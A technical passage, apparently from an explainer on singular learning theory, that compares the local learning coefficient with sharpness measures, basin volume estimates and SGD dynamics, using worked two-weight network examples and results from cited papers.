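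*Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) estimated learning capacity by training 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes and fitting a curve to their test losses. Learning capacity describes an architecture and a training method, so unlike the LLC, it cannot distinguish between two solutions of the same network. For image classifiers, it was at most about 2% of the number of weights. The paper proposes using it to choose between architectures, but the evidence is weak. Kendall's τ between learning capacity and test loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on the text dataset WikiText-2.

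They also compared the learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold, a version of MacKay's count in which each direction counts as either 0 or 1. They chose the threshold by optimizing a bound on the generalization error. The correlation τ was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, it was 0.2 and not statistically significant. LeNet's estimated learning capacity on the full MNIST sample was 231, with an uncertainty of 204, so the low correlation could reflect noise in the estimates as easily as a real difference.

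## Sharpness and the reparametrization objection

MacKay's count limits how much each eigenvalue of the Hessian can contribute. Sharpness measures describe how steeply the loss rises around a minimum, using either the full size of the eigenvalues or the loss a short distance away. Researchers have long used these measures to predict how well a network will do on new data, but rescaling the network's weights can change most of them by any amount without changing what the network computes. Rescaling does not affect the LLC, but it can affect estimates of the LLC.

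### Flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima generalize better. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays about the same. They reasoned from the minimum description length principle, which favors models that take few bits to write down. In a flat region, the weights can be rounded coarsely without harming performance, so the description is short. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they also argued that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

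Keskar and colleagues renewed interest in the idea in 2017. They found that training with large batches of examples tends to end at sharp minima, while small batches lead to flatter ones that generalize better. They measured sharpness by the highest loss in a small box around the minimum. Other common measures are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

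### The objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that these sharpness measures can give very different values for networks that behave identically. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α can change the sharpness, but the network still computes the same function and so generalizes equally well.

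The two-weight network with target slope 1 has the same symmetry. Without the factor of ½, its excess loss is

K = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

At the minimum (a, 1/a), the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is 2(a² + 1/a²), which is also its trace. This is 4 at a = 1 and 200.02 at a = 10, although the network computes f(x) = x at both points.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and therefore its trace, is arbitrarily large. Some researchers had defined wide valleys in a way that allows a few large eigenvalues, so the paper also considers the rest of the spectrum. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, rescaling the layers can push at least r − k eigenvalues above any chosen value at once.

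Rescaling can change the highest loss near a minimum just as easily. Within 0.1 of (1, 1), the loss of the two-weight network reaches only 0.021. But (10, 0.1) is 0.1 away from (10, 0), where the network always outputs zero and the loss is 1. The general proof also shrinks one layer's weights until a ball of fixed radius around the minimum includes the point where they are all zero. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with it.

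Measuring flatness by the volume of the whole connected low-loss region fails for a different reason, which is that the volume can be infinite. In the two-weight network, this region lies between the curves w₂ = (1 − √ε)/w₁ and w₂ = (1 + √ε)/w₁. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 is about 4.6√ε. The stretch from 10 to 100 has the same area, as does every later tenfold stretch, so the total is infinite. The volume is also infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is entirely zero, so this measure cannot distinguish between such minima. The LLC avoids this problem because its definition counts only the points in a small ball.

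The objection also applies to changes of coordinates. If we write the weights as w = g(u), the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g, so a suitable g can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. Practitioners routinely make such changes, as in weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as s·v/|v| with a scale s. The length of v has no effect on the network, but shrinking v increases the curvature with respect to v without limit. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no clear connection with generalization unless one specifies the parametrization.

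### Why the LLC does not change

The LLC is ½ everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. This follows from a general result that Lau and colleagues prove by comparing volumes.

Let φ be a one-to-one map from a neighbourhood of w* to new coordinates, with both φ and its inverse smooth. Each point keeps its loss. By the change-of-variables formula, the volume of the low-loss set in the new coordinates is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dφ(w)| dw,

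where the integral runs over the low-loss set in the old coordinates and Dφ is the matrix of derivatives of φ. The determinant is continuous and never zero, so on a small closed ball its absolute value lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Therefore

c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

If V(ε) follows the law c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1), then Ṽ(ε) has the same λ and m, since constant factors cannot change either power. The map generally changes the ball's shape, but every small enough neighbourhood of w* gives the same exponent.

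This argument covers rescaling as well as changes of coordinates. The map that multiplies w₁ by 10 and divides w₂ by 10 is smooth, has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. It takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), so the two points have the same LLC. The comparison of volumes does not require an analytic loss, so if a ReLU network obeys the volume law at one minimum, it obeys the law with the same exponent at every rescaled copy of that minimum.

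Weight normalization adds a parameter, so it is not a one-to-one change of coordinates. But when the scale s is not zero, there are smooth coordinates in which the loss does not depend on the extra coordinate, so the LLC stays the same.

Muta and Imaizumi call the LLC a "new notion of flatness" because of this invariance. Unlike the older notions, it does not depend on steepness at all, even across minima that no symmetry connects.

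### Limits of the invariance

Lau and colleagues point out that the volume V(ε) is not invariant. In small discs of equal radius around (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at the second point. Specifying the strip there takes about 2.8 more bits, however small the tolerance. The LLC measures only how many bits each halving of the tolerance adds, which is ½ at both points. The original objection therefore still applies to a measurement of volume at one tolerance.

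The exponent itself can change if the inverse of the map is not smooth. For example, K = w² has an LLC of ½ at w = 0. Substituting w = u³ gives K = u⁶, which is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/6), so the LLC is 1/6. The map from u to u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its derivative 3u² vanishes at zero, so its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope there and no positive constant c₁ exists.

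This substitution belongs to a family that Dinh and colleagues use to illustrate their objection. For a single parameter θ with a minimum at θ₀, they consider new coordinates of the form

η = (|θ − θ₀|² + b)^a (θ − θ₀),

with b ≥ 0 and a > −½. If b is positive, the change of coordinates is smooth in both directions near θ₀. It alters the curvature there but not the LLC. If b = 0 and a = −1/3, then η is the cube root of θ − θ₀ and the LLC falls to a third of its value. In its most general form, then, the objection applies to the LLC too.

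The fall from ½ to 1/6 comes from measuring length in u instead of w. If we still measure length in w, the integral over u gains a factor of 3u², and the formula (h + 1)/(2k), with h = 2 and k = 3, gives 3/6 = ½ again. The LLC therefore depends on the coordinates we use to measure volume, but it stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth.

Invariance under reparametrization is not by itself a reason to prefer the LLC to Hessian rank, because Hessian rank at a minimum of the loss is also invariant when the reparametrization has an invertible Jacobian J. The Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ, which has the same rank. The substitution w = u³, whose Jacobian is zero at u = 0, changes both quantities. For the loss w², it lowers the Hessian rank at the minimum from 1 to 0.

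Rank is less reliably invariant in practice than in theory. Away from a minimum, the gradient adds another term to the transformed Hessian. For example, K = w² has second derivative 2 at w = 0.1, but with u = w² as the coordinate near that point, K = u and the second derivative is zero. Counting eigenvalues above a cut-off is not invariant even at a minimum. With a cut-off of 10, the count for the two-weight network is zero at (1, 1) and one at (10, 0.1).

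### Rescaling and the estimator

The LLC estimator averages the rise in loss over random changes to the weights, as some older sharpness measures do. Lau and colleagues compare it with a measure that adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight. This noise raises the loss on average by about σ²/2 times the Hessian's trace. With σ = 0.01, the average rise is about 0.0002 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1).

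The steepness of a quadratic loss cancels out in the LLC estimator as long as the pull towards w* is comparatively weak. Rescaling the parameters can change the estimate by making that pull relatively stronger. For the loss K = ½w², with 60,000 examples and a pull of strength 1, perfect sampling gives an estimate of 0.50. If we describe the same model using v = 100w, the loss becomes ½v²/10,000, and a pull of strength 1 on v reduces the estimate to 0.18.

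The step size causes a further problem. With 60,000 examples and exact gradients, the sampler becomes unstable around (1, 1) at steps above about 0.00018, and around (10, 0.1) at steps above about 0.0000037. If a network has one very steep layer and one very shallow layer, the steep layer requires steps so small that the sampler barely explores the shallow one.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on a small ReLU network by rescaling two adjacent layers. They varied the factor α over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. To make this feasible, they used a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size, and set it by hand with factors of α² and 1/α² for the two layers. They also computed the LLC from the loss on the full dataset instead of small batches.

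This is a fairly easy test because the preconditioner was set by hand. If both the gradient steps and the noise match the rescaling, the sampler repeats its original path in the new coordinates, apart from the effect of the pull. The update printed in the paper scales only the gradient step, although sampling the intended distribution requires scaling the noise too. The experiment shows that estimates can be invariant when the experimenter already knows the rescaling. In a trained network nobody knows the right scales in advance, and Lau and colleagues say that the sampler would have to learn them. They did not test invariance under other changes of coordinates.

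### Sharpness measures that survive rescaling

Several researchers responded to the objection by redefining sharpness so that reparametrization does not change it. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), these invariant measures have restored the preference for flat minima. The paper argues that sharpness should be interpreted through the complexity of the function a network has learned, without assuming that flatter is always better.

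One remedy is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (*ASAM*, 2021) define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss when the vector of relative changes has length at most ρ. In the two-weight network, relative changes of s and t move the weights from the minimum (a, 1/a) to (a(1 + s), (1 + t)/a). Their product is (1 + s)(1 + t), which does not depend on a, so with ρ = 0.1 adaptive sharpness is 0.021 everywhere on the curve. Kwon and colleagues prove the same invariance for any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged.

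They treat the measure that Keskar and colleagues used in 2017 as a special case, because its box is wider for larger weights. But the box lets each weight w move by up to a fixed multiple of |w| + 1, and the added 1 prevents exact invariance. With a multiple of 0.1, the highest loss in the box is 0.19 around (1, 1) and 1.77 around (10, 0.1).

Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, so their measure is only approximately invariant in practice. Without the constant, a weight of zero could not move, so a bowl such as w₁² + w₂² would have an adaptive sharpness of zero at the origin, no matter how steep it was.

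In their experiments, adaptive sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than ordinary sharpness did. They also derive a bound on the population loss, but rescaling can change the bound because one of its terms increases with the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). *FAM* (2023) describes their training method as lacking a theoretical connection to generalization.

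Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the connection to generalization and derive a measure from it. They treat the earlier part of a network as producing features φ(x), which a layer of weights W then multiplies. If a matrix A perturbs the features, then

W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x),

so a relative change in the features has the same effect as a relative change in that layer's weights. Their measure, relative flatness, multiplies the layer's second derivatives by products of its weights. For a layer with one weight w, it is w² times the second derivative of the loss. In the two-weight network this gives a² · 2/a² = 2 for the first layer, whatever a is. Rescaling whole layers or single neurons leaves the measure unchanged.

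The connection to generalization assumes that the training examples represent the data distribution well in feature space, that the labels are free of noise, and that the weights are at a local minimum of the training loss. It also assumes that small changes in the features do not change the correct label, which Petzka and colleagues consider reasonable for image classification.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, use how unevenly the curvature is distributed within a layer. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by the sum of the eigenvalues to get fractions pᵢ. Rényi sharpness is minus the Rényi entropy of these fractions,

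−(1/(1 − q)) log Σ pᵢ^q,

where q is a positive number other than 1. Rescaling the whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in the fractions.

The proof of invariance covers only rescaling whole layers, with activations such as ReLU. Rescaling a single hidden unit can still change the result. Suppose a layer's Hessian is diagonal with two equal entries, for weights into two different units. With q = 2, the Rényi sharpness is −0.69. Dividing one weight by 10 and multiplying that unit's outgoing weights by 10 makes that weight's entry 100 times larger and raises the Rényi sharpness to −0.02.

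Rényi sharpness can also rank minima in the opposite order to the LLC. If a model has 100 weights and its Hessian has 100 equal positive eigenvalues, Rényi sharpness is as low as possible, but the LLC is 50. If only one eigenvalue is positive and the loss is constant in the other 99 directions, Rényi sharpness is as high as possible, but the LLC is ½. Zhang and colleagues regard an even spectrum as a sign of good generalization, whereas the model with 99 free directions is simpler by the LLC. Their theory assumes that all eigenvalues are positive, so it does not directly cover the model with free directions.

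### Transforming the metric

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that even ordinary Hessian measures are invariant under changes of coordinates if calculated correctly. Their argument uses a metric, a positive definite matrix G that determines the lengths of small steps in weight space. Ordinary distance corresponds to the identity matrix, which people usually leave out of their formulas and then forget to transform when they change coordinates.

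If w = g(u), the metric becomes JᵀGJ and the Hessian becomes JᵀHJ. The matrix G⁻¹H then becomes J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J, which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant. For example, substituting w₁ = u³ in the two-weight network raises the ordinary trace at (1, 1) from 4 to 20. In the new coordinates the metric has diagonal entries 9 and 1, so the trace of G⁻¹H is still 18/9 + 2/1 = 4.

This does not solve the rescaling problem. A change of coordinates relabels the same point, whereas a symmetry moves the network to a different point in the same space. With the ordinary metric, the trace is still 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two cases and leave symmetries to future work. The table compares the measures on the two-weight network. Its last column uses the coordinates u and w₂ instead of w₁ and w₂ for the network at (1, 1).

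| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | At (1, 1), with w₁ = u³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 | 20 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.1 | 0.021 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.125 |
| Relative flatness of first layer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Trace of G⁻¹H | 4 | 200.02 | 4 |
| Hessian rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLC | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Ignoring the metric can also distort Bayesian comparisons. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network, reparametrized it with weight normalization and recalculated a standard approximation to its log marginal likelihood. The loss term stayed at −143.4, but the approximation fell from −212.7 to −227.1. Taken literally, this difference favours the original parametrization over an equivalent one by a factor of nearly two million.

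The pull toward w* in the LLC estimator also depends on a metric, because it is calculated from the squared distance to w*. In the example with v = 100w, transforming the metric along with the coordinates reduces the strength of the pull on v from 1 to 0.0001, and the estimate returns to 0.50. The theoretical LLC does not depend on a metric, so it needs no correction.

Any positive definite metric gives invariance under changes of coordinates, so invariance does not determine which metric to use. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this matrix is not invertible for overparametrized networks, so it is not a valid metric for them, and that practitioners usually add a small multiple δ of the identity to it.

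At a minimum where the network reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher matrix G equals the Hessian H. Restricted to the directions with nonzero eigenvalues, G⁻¹H is then the identity, so its trace is the rank of the Hessian. Adding δ times the identity to G changes the trace to the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues. With the Fisher metric, the trace at such a minimum is therefore an effective parameter count rather than a measure of steepness.

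## The volume of low-loss parameters around a solution

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the learning coefficient as a measure of how broad a basin is, a basin being the region of low-loss weights around a solution. This is only partly right. Taking logarithms in the volume law gives, for small ε,

log V(ε) ≈ λ log ε + (m − 1) log(−log ε) + log c.

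The LLC is the rate at which the log-volume falls as the tolerance shrinks. The volume at any given tolerance also depends on the constant c, which the LLC does not include.

### What the constant contains

The two-weight network with target slope 1 has a valley of minima whose low-loss strip is about 2√ε wide at (1, 1). A disc of radius 0.1 around that point contains about 0.2 of the valley's length, so V(ε) ≈ 0.4√ε and c ≈ 0.4. A disc of radius 0.2 contains twice as much of the valley, so c is about 0.8. Multiplying the loss by 4 makes the strip half as wide, which halves c. The exponent stays at ½ when either the radius or the scale of the loss changes.

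The constant therefore depends on both the curvature across the flat set and the extent of the flat set within the ball. It also depends on the coordinates. Measuring one weight in units a thousand times smaller multiplies every volume by 1,000, which leaves the ratio of two basins' volumes unchanged. A non-linear change of coordinates, however, can enlarge one basin relative to another.

Curvature affects the volume more as the number of parameters grows. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume.

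### When the lower exponent gives the smaller basin

If basin A has volume 10⁻⁶·ε^(1/4) and basin B has volume ε^(1/2), then A has the lower LLC but is larger only when ε is below 10⁻²⁴.

| Tolerance ε | Volume of A | Volume of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻³² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, B is 100,000 times larger. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a change of 10⁻²⁴ in a loss close to 1, so nobody training a network would see A's advantage.

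In general, the two volumes are equal at

ε = (c_A/c_B)^(1/(λ_B − λ_A)).

When the gap between the LLCs is bigger, the crossover happens at a larger tolerance. If the gap were 6 instead of ¼, with the same constants, A would have the larger volume at any tolerance below 0.1. Gaps of that size are common between large networks, but the constants can differ by far more than a factor of a million. If one minimum is twice as wide as another along 2,000 curved directions, its constant is about 10⁶⁰² times as large. At a tolerance of 1/60,000, the narrower minimum would need an LLC about 126 lower to have the same volume.

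The exponent itself can also look different at practical tolerances. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring it at a chosen tolerance, as

λ(ε) = d log V/d log ε.

They illustrate this with the loss K = a²w² + w⁴, where a is small. The LLC is ½ because the quadratic term dominates when w is close enough to zero. Both terms equal a⁴ at w = a (the paper gives the crossover as a^(1/4)). If a = 0.01, λ(ε) is close to ¼ at tolerances well above 10⁻⁸ and approaches ½ only well below that. They say that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

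A single value of λ(ε) still contains no constant, but integrating λ(ε) over log ε between two tolerances gives the change in log-volume between them. The volume at one tolerance and the exponent at all the others therefore determine every volume.

### Posterior mass

The LLC and the constants also determine how the Bayesian posterior divides its mass between two regions. If the regions have equal loss and multiplicity 1, and we ignore sampling noise, the ratio of A's mass to B's grows like n^(λ_B − λ_A). The region with the lower LLC therefore has more mass once n is large enough, and the constants determine how large n must be. For the two basins in the table, A's mass exceeds B's after about 10²⁴ examples.

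The constants can also make little difference. In the line-and-origin example of Lau and colleagues, with a flat prior, the mass near the origin is about 2.85·n^(−1/4) for large n. The mass near the whole infinite line is about 2.78·n^(−1/2), which is finite because the low-loss strip narrows quickly away from w₂ = 0. Since the constants are nearly equal, the ratio of the masses is close to n^(1/4), and the origin has about ten times the line's mass at 10,000 examples.

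On real data, the bounded random term in the free energy multiplies the ratio of masses by another factor, which can make the crossover happen earlier or later.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

These results describe a network drawn at random from the posterior. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of the loss on small random batches. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

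One way to connect SGD to the Bayesian posterior is to treat the randomness of the batches as noise in a Langevin process. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise whose covariance varies slowly with the weights. Under these assumptions, SGD resembles sampling from a posterior at a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

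Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions, which prevents the distribution of the weights from settling to the posterior. For example, if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally far in every direction on a quadratic loss. In the posterior, they would spread only a tenth as far in a direction with 100 times the curvature.

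*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a reason to expect drift towards lower LLCs when the noise is equally strong in all directions. For the earlier loss K = w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is ½ on the axis w₁ = 0, except at the origin, and ¼ on the axis w₂ = 0. Weights that start on the axis w₁ = 0 move within a valley whose width is proportional to 1/w₂². The valley widens towards the origin, so random motion carries the weights that way, with an average drift of −2/w₂. The drift becomes infinitely strong at the origin, where the weights move onto the other axis and stay on it.

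Larsson's theorem extends this picture to any analytic loss and identifies a candidate for the limiting motion on each set of minima with the same LLC and multiplicity, but it does not prove that the process converges to that motion. The theorem concerns small learning rates on a fixed training set, whereas the posterior results concern large samples. The weights move only along connected minima, so the argument does not explain why training ends in one basin rather than another. The theorem also does not cover noise that follows the Hessian or networks with non-analytic activations.

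Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some low-loss regions are hard to reach. Their theory predicts that SGD settles into a modified posterior that accounts for this accessibility. To test it, they trained many identical networks on a small two-dimensional dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. The share of solutions in each cluster differed from the share in an approximate posterior, with SGD favouring one cluster. Correcting the posterior for accessibility nearly removed the difference. However, they chose the correction's length scale by comparing predictions with the observed SGD solutions, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. They also assume that training reaches a steady state, and their theory does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

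A more direct test is to compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) did this for networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to count the networks with no training errors at each test accuracy. With 30 MNIST training images, the most common test accuracy among these networks was 28.5% for the base architecture, compared with 58.7% after full-batch gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

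Across three architectures and two datasets, gradient descent's advantage was 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. Volume therefore explains more of the result as data increases, but gradient descent does not simply find a typical network with no training errors. The networks were not compared at equal loss, because gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after it reaches zero training errors. The experiment also tests the role of volume but not of the exponent, because binary weights have no LLC.

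In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study a procedure that draws random weights until they fit the training data. They prove that this procedure generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases, and that it can generalize worse than gradient descent when networks are wide.

Scherlis and Belrose think it likely that real training does not sample from the posterior. They favour the weaker hypothesis that volume decides between basins, even if SGD distributes itself unevenly within each one. For two low-loss regions A and B, the ratio of the probabilities that training ends in them is exactly

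(volume of A/volume of B) × (average density in A/average density in B).

Here volumes and densities are relative to the distribution of initial weights. The density ratio includes every bias of the optimizer that volume does not explain. They hypothesize that the volume ratio has the larger effect, but testing this requires a way to measure the volumes.

### Estimating the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, which they call the anchor, and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. They measure the change in behaviour as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the anchor and those of the altered network on held-out inputs. The usual threshold is 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. The divergence is zero at the anchor by definition, so the anchor need not be a minimum of the loss. Using divergence also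 excludes networks that have the same loss as the anchor but make different predictions.

They count only points reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the threshold, and weight each point by the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its initial weights. The result, the local volume, is the probability that a random initialization lands in the region. It is finite even when some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every test image.

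This weighting settles the question of coordinates, but rescaled copies of a network still have different volumes. With standard normal initial weights, the probability density in the two-weight network is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The difference is real, because random weights almost never land near (10, 0.1), but it also means that a local volume covers only one of the places where the same function occurs.

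The simplest estimator picks random directions and searches along each for the radius r at which the cost reaches the threshold. For an unweighted volume in d dimensions, it then averages r^d and multiplies by a known constant. The average is correct in principle, but rare directions with very large radii dominate it. For an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10, almost every random direction gives a radius close to 1.41, while a ball of the same volume has a radius of 3.16. A typical estimate of the ellipsoid's volume is therefore too small by about 350 orders of magnitude.

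Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by importance sampling. They bias the random directions towards those in which the loss seems to rise slowly, then divide out that bias. For large networks, they identify these directions from the averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so they treat the larger of two estimates as the more accurate.

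They tested the method on a 4,810-weight image classifier trained on handwritten digits, a 3.4-million-weight ConvNeXt image network trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about twelve factors of ten per weight. The local volume of both larger networks tended to fall during training.

They also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt, with an extra loss term that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. It fitted the training data but generalized worse than the normal network, and it ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume had been larger for much of training, until around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and the "poison" images also diverged sharply.

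They prefer volume to the LLC largely because of the crossover problem. They want to compare unrelated networks at finite thresholds, and the constants may differ greatly between such networks. The volume method also works away from a minimum without needing a pull to keep the samples nearby. It needs only a modest number of random directions, whereas the LLC estimator needs a long sampling run.

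The method trades accuracy for speed. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. When they varied the threshold ε, Pythia's estimated volume changed roughly in proportion to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. This scaling would correspond to the highest possible LLC, but published LLC estimates are far lower. They suggest that the choice of cost function or the Gaussian weighting explains the difference.

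The sampling method could produce this result by itself. Almost every random direction has some component along the curved directions, so the loss rises quadratically along it and r is proportional to √ε. This makes r^d proportional to ε^(d/2), no matter how many weights are free. Only extremely rare, almost entirely flat directions would give a lower exponent, so the observed slope is weak evidence about the LLC.

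As a possible check, Scherlis and Belrose suggest thermodynamic integration, which combines sampling runs at many temperatures. If Z(t) is the integral of exp(−tK) over the neighbourhood, with the Gaussian pull included, then

d log Z/d log t = −t·E[K].

The right-hand side is minus the LLC estimate at t = nβ. Each estimate gives the slope of log Z at one temperature, and integrating the slopes over all temperatures gives log Z. Computing log Z this way would be much slower than their method. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related approach to measure how much low-loss volume lies at a fixed distance from a trained network. It introduces the loss gradually through a series of temperatures, because uniform sampling can miss most of the low-loss directions.

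Fan and colleagues used the simpler estimator, with 500 random directions and usually a loss threshold of 0.1, to study which basins training reaches. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume around each network using the training loss on the smallest dataset, which all of them fitted. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained on the smallest dataset had the largest volume and the worst test accuracy. Training thus seems to tend to reach large basins, but the network in the largest basin does not always generalize best.

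In some tests on spiral-shaped data and modular arithmetic, training found basins smaller than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues note that many small basins can together occupy more volume than one large one, so training could still favor solutions with more total volume. Neither the volume around one solution nor its LLC measures how many similar solutions exist elsewhere.

### An optimizer that seeks volume

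Lau and colleagues tested whether LLC estimates respond to an optimizer designed to find large low-loss regions. Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues developed, tries to minimize the local free energy

F(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²) dw.

The integral is large when much of the volume near w* has low loss. The gradient of F is γ(w* − w̄), where w̄ is the average of weights sampled from the density inside the integral. Each update therefore moves the network towards the average of nearby low-loss weights. Among solutions of equal loss, those with a lower LLC have a lower F because of the term λ log n, so entropy-SGD should tend to find them.

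The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 1,863,690 weights. Lau and colleagues trained it on MNIST for 200 epochs, 80 times with ordinary SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, changing only the random seed. The LLC estimates were around 1,000 for both optimizers, about 0.1% of the theoretical maximum of d/2. They were lower for entropy-SGD throughout training and varied little between seeds. The ranking of the two optimizers was fairly robust to changes in the strength of the pull and the length of the sampling runs.

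The experiment supports using the estimator to rank solutions, but it does not establish that entropy-SGD's solutions had a lower theoretical LLC. Entropy-SGD also lowers F by finding gentler curvature, which changes the constant but not the exponent. The estimates were sensitive to curvature too, because the main runs used a pull of strength 100. At that strength, a quadratic direction with eigenvalue 0.01 would contribute only 0.18 instead of ½, even with perfect sampling. The runs were also only 400 steps long, which further reduces the contribution of gently curved directions. Gentler curvature could therefore have lowered entropy-SGD's estimates even if the LLC was exactly the same.

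## Tolerance to weight noise, quantization and pruning

Independent noise and ordinary rounding raise a network's loss by an amount that depends on curvature, which the LLC does not measure. A low LLC therefore does not by itself mean that the network will keep working when its weights change. The LLC matters more when the changes follow the shape of the low-loss region.

### Fixed noise and posterior-shaped noise

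Adding Gaussian noise of small variance σ² to every weight raises the average loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The LLC estimator instead samples from a posterior that has less noise in steep directions than in shallow ones. If the pull towards w* is weak, the average loss then rises by about λ/(nβ), regardless of the curvature.

Networks can rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of noise. Suppose networks A and B each have 100 weights. A has one curved direction, with eigenvalue 1,000, and B has 100 curved directions, each with eigenvalue 1.

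| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | ½ | 50 |
| Hessian trace | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average rise in loss with σ = 0.01 on every weight | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average rise with posterior-shaped noise, nβ = 5,450 | 0.00009 | 0.0092 |

Networks with the same LLC can also differ in their tolerance to noise of a fixed size. In the two-weight network with target slope 0, the LLC is ½ at both (1, 0) and the origin. Noise with σ = 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.00005 at (1, 0) but by only 0.000000005 at the origin, where every second derivative is zero.

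Murfet's 2024 post *Simple versus short* describes a setting in which a lower coefficient does accompany robustness. In it, a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that runs any program written on its tape, misreads one symbol of the program with a small probability ε. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the probability of a wrong output.

If the machine reads the symbol once, with probability ε of misreading it, and any misreading makes the output wrong, the loss is proportional to ε². The LLC is then ½ when only that symbol can vary. If the program instead reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, a wrong output requires at least two misreadings. This happens with probability of about 3ε², so the loss is proportional to ε⁴ and the LLC is ¼. In general, tolerating s misreadings lowers the LLC to 1/(2s + 2) or less. The voting instructions make the program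 longer, so the shorter program can have the higher LLC.

### A code for singular models

The minimum description length principle judges a model by how few bits are needed to transmit the data using it. In a two-part code, the first part identifies a probability distribution and the second encodes the data using that distribution. An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. Describing the distribution more precisely lengthens the first part but usually shortens the second.

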